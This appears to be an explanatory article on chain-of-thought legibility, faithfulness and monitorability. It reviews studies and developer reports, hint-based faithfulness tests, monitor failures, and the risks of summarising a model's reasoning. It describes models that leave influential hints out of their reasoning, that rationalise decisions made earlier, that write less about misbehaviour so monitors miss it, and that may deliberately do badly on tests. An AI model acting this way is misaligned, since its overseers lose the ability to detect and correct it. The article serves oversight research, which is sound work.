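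| Legible and unfaithful | The same sentences | The manager's note |
| Illegible and faithful | "40 shed 20, twin 4s hold 28, sub-bar, out" | The arithmetic |
| Illegible and unfaithful | The same shorthand | The manager's note |

A person can judge legibility by reading the text, but can't tell the first row from the second just by reading. The lender would need an experiment, such as changing the application to earn 45 points while leaving the note in place. A model that follows the arithmetic would then approve the loan, and one that follows the note would still reject it.

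Readers who see shorthand can tell that they might be missing something. They get no such warning from clear reasoning that omits the note, so it is more likely to mislead them. Readability and faithfulness are also matters of degree. A long chain of thought might start with clear arithmetic, drift into shorthand, and end with a tidy justification for something the model decided earlier.

### Useful for training, tiring to read

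In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (August 2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether the reasoning that helps models most is also the reasoning people find easiest to read. They fine-tuned (further trained) four small language models on questions about events that overlap in time. Each question came with a list of facts, a correct answer and a reasoning trace.

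The traces came in four kinds. The first was the original reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model known for long chains of thought. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the second and third kinds, which were summaries of R1's reasoning in under 100 words and explanations of the answer. An algorithm produced the fourth kind by picking out the relevant facts, so these traces were certain to be correct.

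The researchers then showed each of 100 people five examples of one kind of trace. The table gives their ratings, from 1 to 5, and how well each kind of trace worked as training material.

| | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' accuracy after training | Highest for three of four models | In between | In between | Lowest |
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
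| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's reasoning was the best training material for every model except Qwen3-8B, but people found it the hardest to read. The correct traces were the easiest to follow, although people reported working harder on them (2.86) than on the summaries (2.39) or the explanations (2.17). The correct traces and a set of deliberately incorrect traces were the least useful for training.

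The size of the gaps is uncertain. The paper calls the ratings medians, but numbers such as 4.45 look more like averages. Its test statistics also suggest more overlap between groups than the table does. For mental demand, they imply that a randomly chosen reader of the correct traces would report higher demand than a randomly chosen reader of R1's reasoning about three times in ten.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve performance, and produce separate explanations for users. This conclusion goes beyond their experiment, which measured how useful the traces were for teaching other, smaller models on one set of questions. It did not test whether R1 would have answered worse if its reasoning had been more readable. Length may also explain much of the result, because long traces might teach a small model more while being harder for people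 to read.

The study also asked people to rate "faithfulness", but the two statements it used were about missing steps and consistency with the facts, which readers can check without knowing anything about the model's computation. Such ratings reveal little about faithfulness in the usual sense, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, the researchers gave R1's reasoning and answer to GPT-4o-mini, told it "You have answered the question correctly", and asked for the reasoning behind "your answer". People rated the resulting explanations 4.26 and 4.29 for faithfulness, although GPT-4o-mini was explaining an answer that R1 had produced.

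### What developers report about legibility

Emmons and colleagues used a language model to grade five models on their legibility and coverage rubric. A score of 100 percent means every trace received the top mark.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
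| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No trace scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The grader took marks off for reasoning that was repetitive, circular or convoluted, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese. Coverage was slightly lower because some traces left out calculations or the final solution. The researchers graded only correct answers to difficult questions, so the scores exclude reasoning that led to wrong answers.

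Participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning very demanding and only moderately easy to follow. This is compatible with R1's score of 99.2 percent, because the rubric does not penalise length or wrong turns. The questions were different, though, so this is not a controlled comparison.

These models date from 2025. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed about newer models up to mid-October 2026. All three companies publish some evidence on legibility, but they define it differently, and only Google DeepMind reports it in the form Davies and Bearman recommend, an average score on a rubric from 0 to 4. Davies and Bearman also recommend that developers calibrate the grader against human ratings, which Emmons and colleagues had not done for the 2025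 scores.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes the model's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Davies and Bearman point out that the report also describes monitoring the model as "more challenging compared to past models". Argon's reasoning can be both legible and harder to monitor because these are different properties.

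### Readable is not the same as monitorable

Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect a particular kind of behaviour, such as cheating, from what a model writes or does. Legibility helps, but the text must also contain the relevant information, and the monitor must recognise it. A legible chain of thought that never mentions the manager's note won't help a monitor detect undue influence.

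OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI measures monitorability by how often a monitor catches misbehaviour when it sees only the model's inputs and reasoning. It compares this monitor with one that sees the model's actions but not its reasoning, and with another that sees both. By this definition, monitorability can fall even if every sentence stays clear, because it depends on whether the reasoning contains incriminating information.

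One concern is that Astra needs written reasoning less than earlier models did. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could do a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. The argument that reasoning on hard tasks must be informative depends on the model needing to write it, and tasks that were hard enough to require written reasoning in 2025 may not require it from Astra.

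Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better behaved, but if the monitor relied on the reasoning, it would also flag a model less often for writing less about its misbehaviour. This is probably a small problem for destructive actions, which OpenAI says a monitor can usually recognise without the reasoning. It is a bigger problem for subtle behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, which can look like an honest mistake.

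The statements about Astra and Argon are about different things, so they don't show that one company's model reasons more readably than the other's. OpenAI's is about what a monitor can detect, while Google's description of the text as legible is about whether people can follow it. Both companies report that their newest model is harder to monitor than earlier ones. Davies and Bearman found no standard test for comparing developers.

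### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

Emmons and colleagues avoid measuring faithfulness because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the model's written reasoning. Researchers instead test for particular ways the written reasoning could be unfaithful.

One common test adds a hint to a question. The researcher asks the question with and without the hint, finds the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

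mention rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) ÷ (all answers that the hint changed)

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the mention rate is 25 percent. In the other 30, the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The researchers took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a statement that an expert endorsed a wrong option. For example, the model correctly answered a history question about pilgrimages to Jerusalem, but switched to an answer about trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" preferred it. It did not switch when the user suggested the same wrong answer as a personal opinion.

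The model chose the expert's wrong option 112 times. It had answered correctly without the hint in only 48 of these cases, so those are the ones in which the hint most plausibly caused the error. In a small set of cases the researchers selected for closer study, 73 percent of the traces mentioned the expert.

Omitting a hint that changed the answer is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning than mentioning it is of faithful reasoning. The omission makes the written reasoning incomplete, but reasoning that mentions the hint could still misdescribe its role. For example, a model might write "The professor prefers C, but I will work it out myself" and then find reasons for C that it would not have found without the hint.

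Another test is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In the loan example, a researcher could change "The total is 28" to "The total is 48". If the model now approves the application, its answer depends on the written total. If it still rejects the application, its answer may not depend on the text, or it may have recalculated the total. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or delete it, then check whether the model still gets the answer right.

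Dependence on the text does not prove faithfulness either. As Davies and Bearman explain, a model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even if the tokens do not describe that computation. Deleting them would then lower the model's accuracy even though they tell a reader little. A third test is to reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that an ordinary reader would not see.

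No single test covers all these problems, so Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report several, with scores from before and after the later stages of training. None of the three companies did so. Anthropic scores unfaithful reasoning in an automated audit of its models' behaviour, and found that some persists but is becoming less common in more powerful models. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, which suggests the opposite trend. Google DeepMind publishes research on faithfulness but does not systematically report it in its safety reports. These trends come from different tests, so they are not evidence that one company's models are more faithful than another's.

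### Summaries and translations

If a chain of thought is too long or too strange to read, a developer can offer readers a summary or a translation. Davies and Bearman describe a report on misbehaving AI agents in which OpenAI printed extracts from the agents' reasoning beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

Summaries of a model's reasoning can save readers a lot of effort. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, summarising R1's reasoning was associated with a fall in mental demand from 4.65 to 2.87 out of 5. It is less clear that readers learn as much from summaries. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read a summary were no better at judging the model's answers than people who read all of its reasoning.

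Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which readers need to judge how confident the model was. It may also make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, or add claims that the original does not support. Suppose the lender's model writes:

"Total 28? Unsure whether the debt figure includes the car loan. Without it, 41. Manager says reject. Go with reject."

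A summary might read, "The applicant scored 28 points, below the required 40." That score is in the original, but the summary leaves out the parts that matter most to someone reviewing the decision, which are the uncertainty about the debt, the alternative total that would have meant approval, and the manager's advice.

A reviewer checking a summary of a model's reasoning should look for claims that the original doesn't support and for omissions that could change a reader's judgement. Checking for omissions is harder to automate because it requires deciding what matters to the reader. A developer could test for them by adding a known doubt or hint to many reasoning texts and counting how many summaries keep it.

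A language model's translation of shorthand such as "twin 4s hold 28" is a guess at what the words mean, and it may fill in missing steps so smoothly that the original seems complete. Comparing translations from several models could reveal ambiguous passages, although similar models might make the same wrong guess. OpenAI printed the original beside the translation, which at least lets an expert check it.

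A summary of a model's reasoning can be no more faithful to the model's computation than the reasoning itself, and summarising can lose more information. For example, if the reasoning mentions an influential hint in 73 percent of cases and summaries keep 80 percent of those mentions, a person who reads only the summaries will learn of the hint in about 58 percent of cases (0.73 × 0.80).

### Evidence for one property, claims about another

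Li and colleagues (November 2026) argue that researchers too often test one property of written reasoning and draw conclusions about another. They cite a survey of papers on chain of thought, about a quarter of which treated the written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable. A visible chain of thought gives people something to read, but it leaves open three separate questions: whether the text reflects the model's computation, whether a monitor can use it, and whether researchers can trace a behaviour to a small part of the network.

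Their first case study is meant to show that a monitor can fail even when there is some evidence that the reasoning is faithful. A model looked for security flaws in code, and the researchers removed a pattern in its internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. They then asked a jury of three language models to grade the model's analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but its grades were right 42 percent of the time, less than the 53 percent it would have scored by marking every analysis correct.

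The jury was too easily convinced by plausible arguments. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one analysis that the jury accepted unanimously, the model claimed that hidden characters could make a program copy more text than it had made room for. The copy would actually fit, because the function that measures the text stops at the same character as the functions that copy it. The analysis was readable, but two human reviewers independently rejected it.

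The second case study uses the expert hints. In a balanced test, a monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases. But none of seven attempts to find a specific place in the network where the hint had its effect gave a reliable result. So the monitor's success is not evidence that anyone understood how the hint worked, or that the reasoning described it faithfully.

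Both cases are flawed examples. In the first, the internal evidence is weak because the effect on verdicts was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and programs given only the text predicted which steps the reasoning contained about as well as programs given the model's internal activity. The jury also had to judge whether an analysis was correct, which is different from noticing that a model is misbehaving. In the second case, all the changed answers were wrong and all the unchanged ones were right, so a monitor could get a perfect score without reading the reasoning.

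The argument does not depend on these experiments. A monitor that lacks chemistry knowledge can fail to understand a page of advanced chemistry even when the page is faithful, and a monitor can catch a model's wrong answer without learning how the model reached it. Li and colleagues claim that evidence for one property is not enough to establish another, but they say they have not shown the properties to be fully independent.

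They propose that researchers state which property they are claiming, which text they examined, and whether they tested or assumed each step between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict. For the hint study, they would accept using the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. They would treat it as an assumption that the answer was based on the written reasoning until someone had tested this, for instance by editing the text.

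Davies and Bearman ask developers to report how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than without it. This measurement would have exposed the weakness in the second case. In the hint study the improvement would have been zero, because a rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 cases right.
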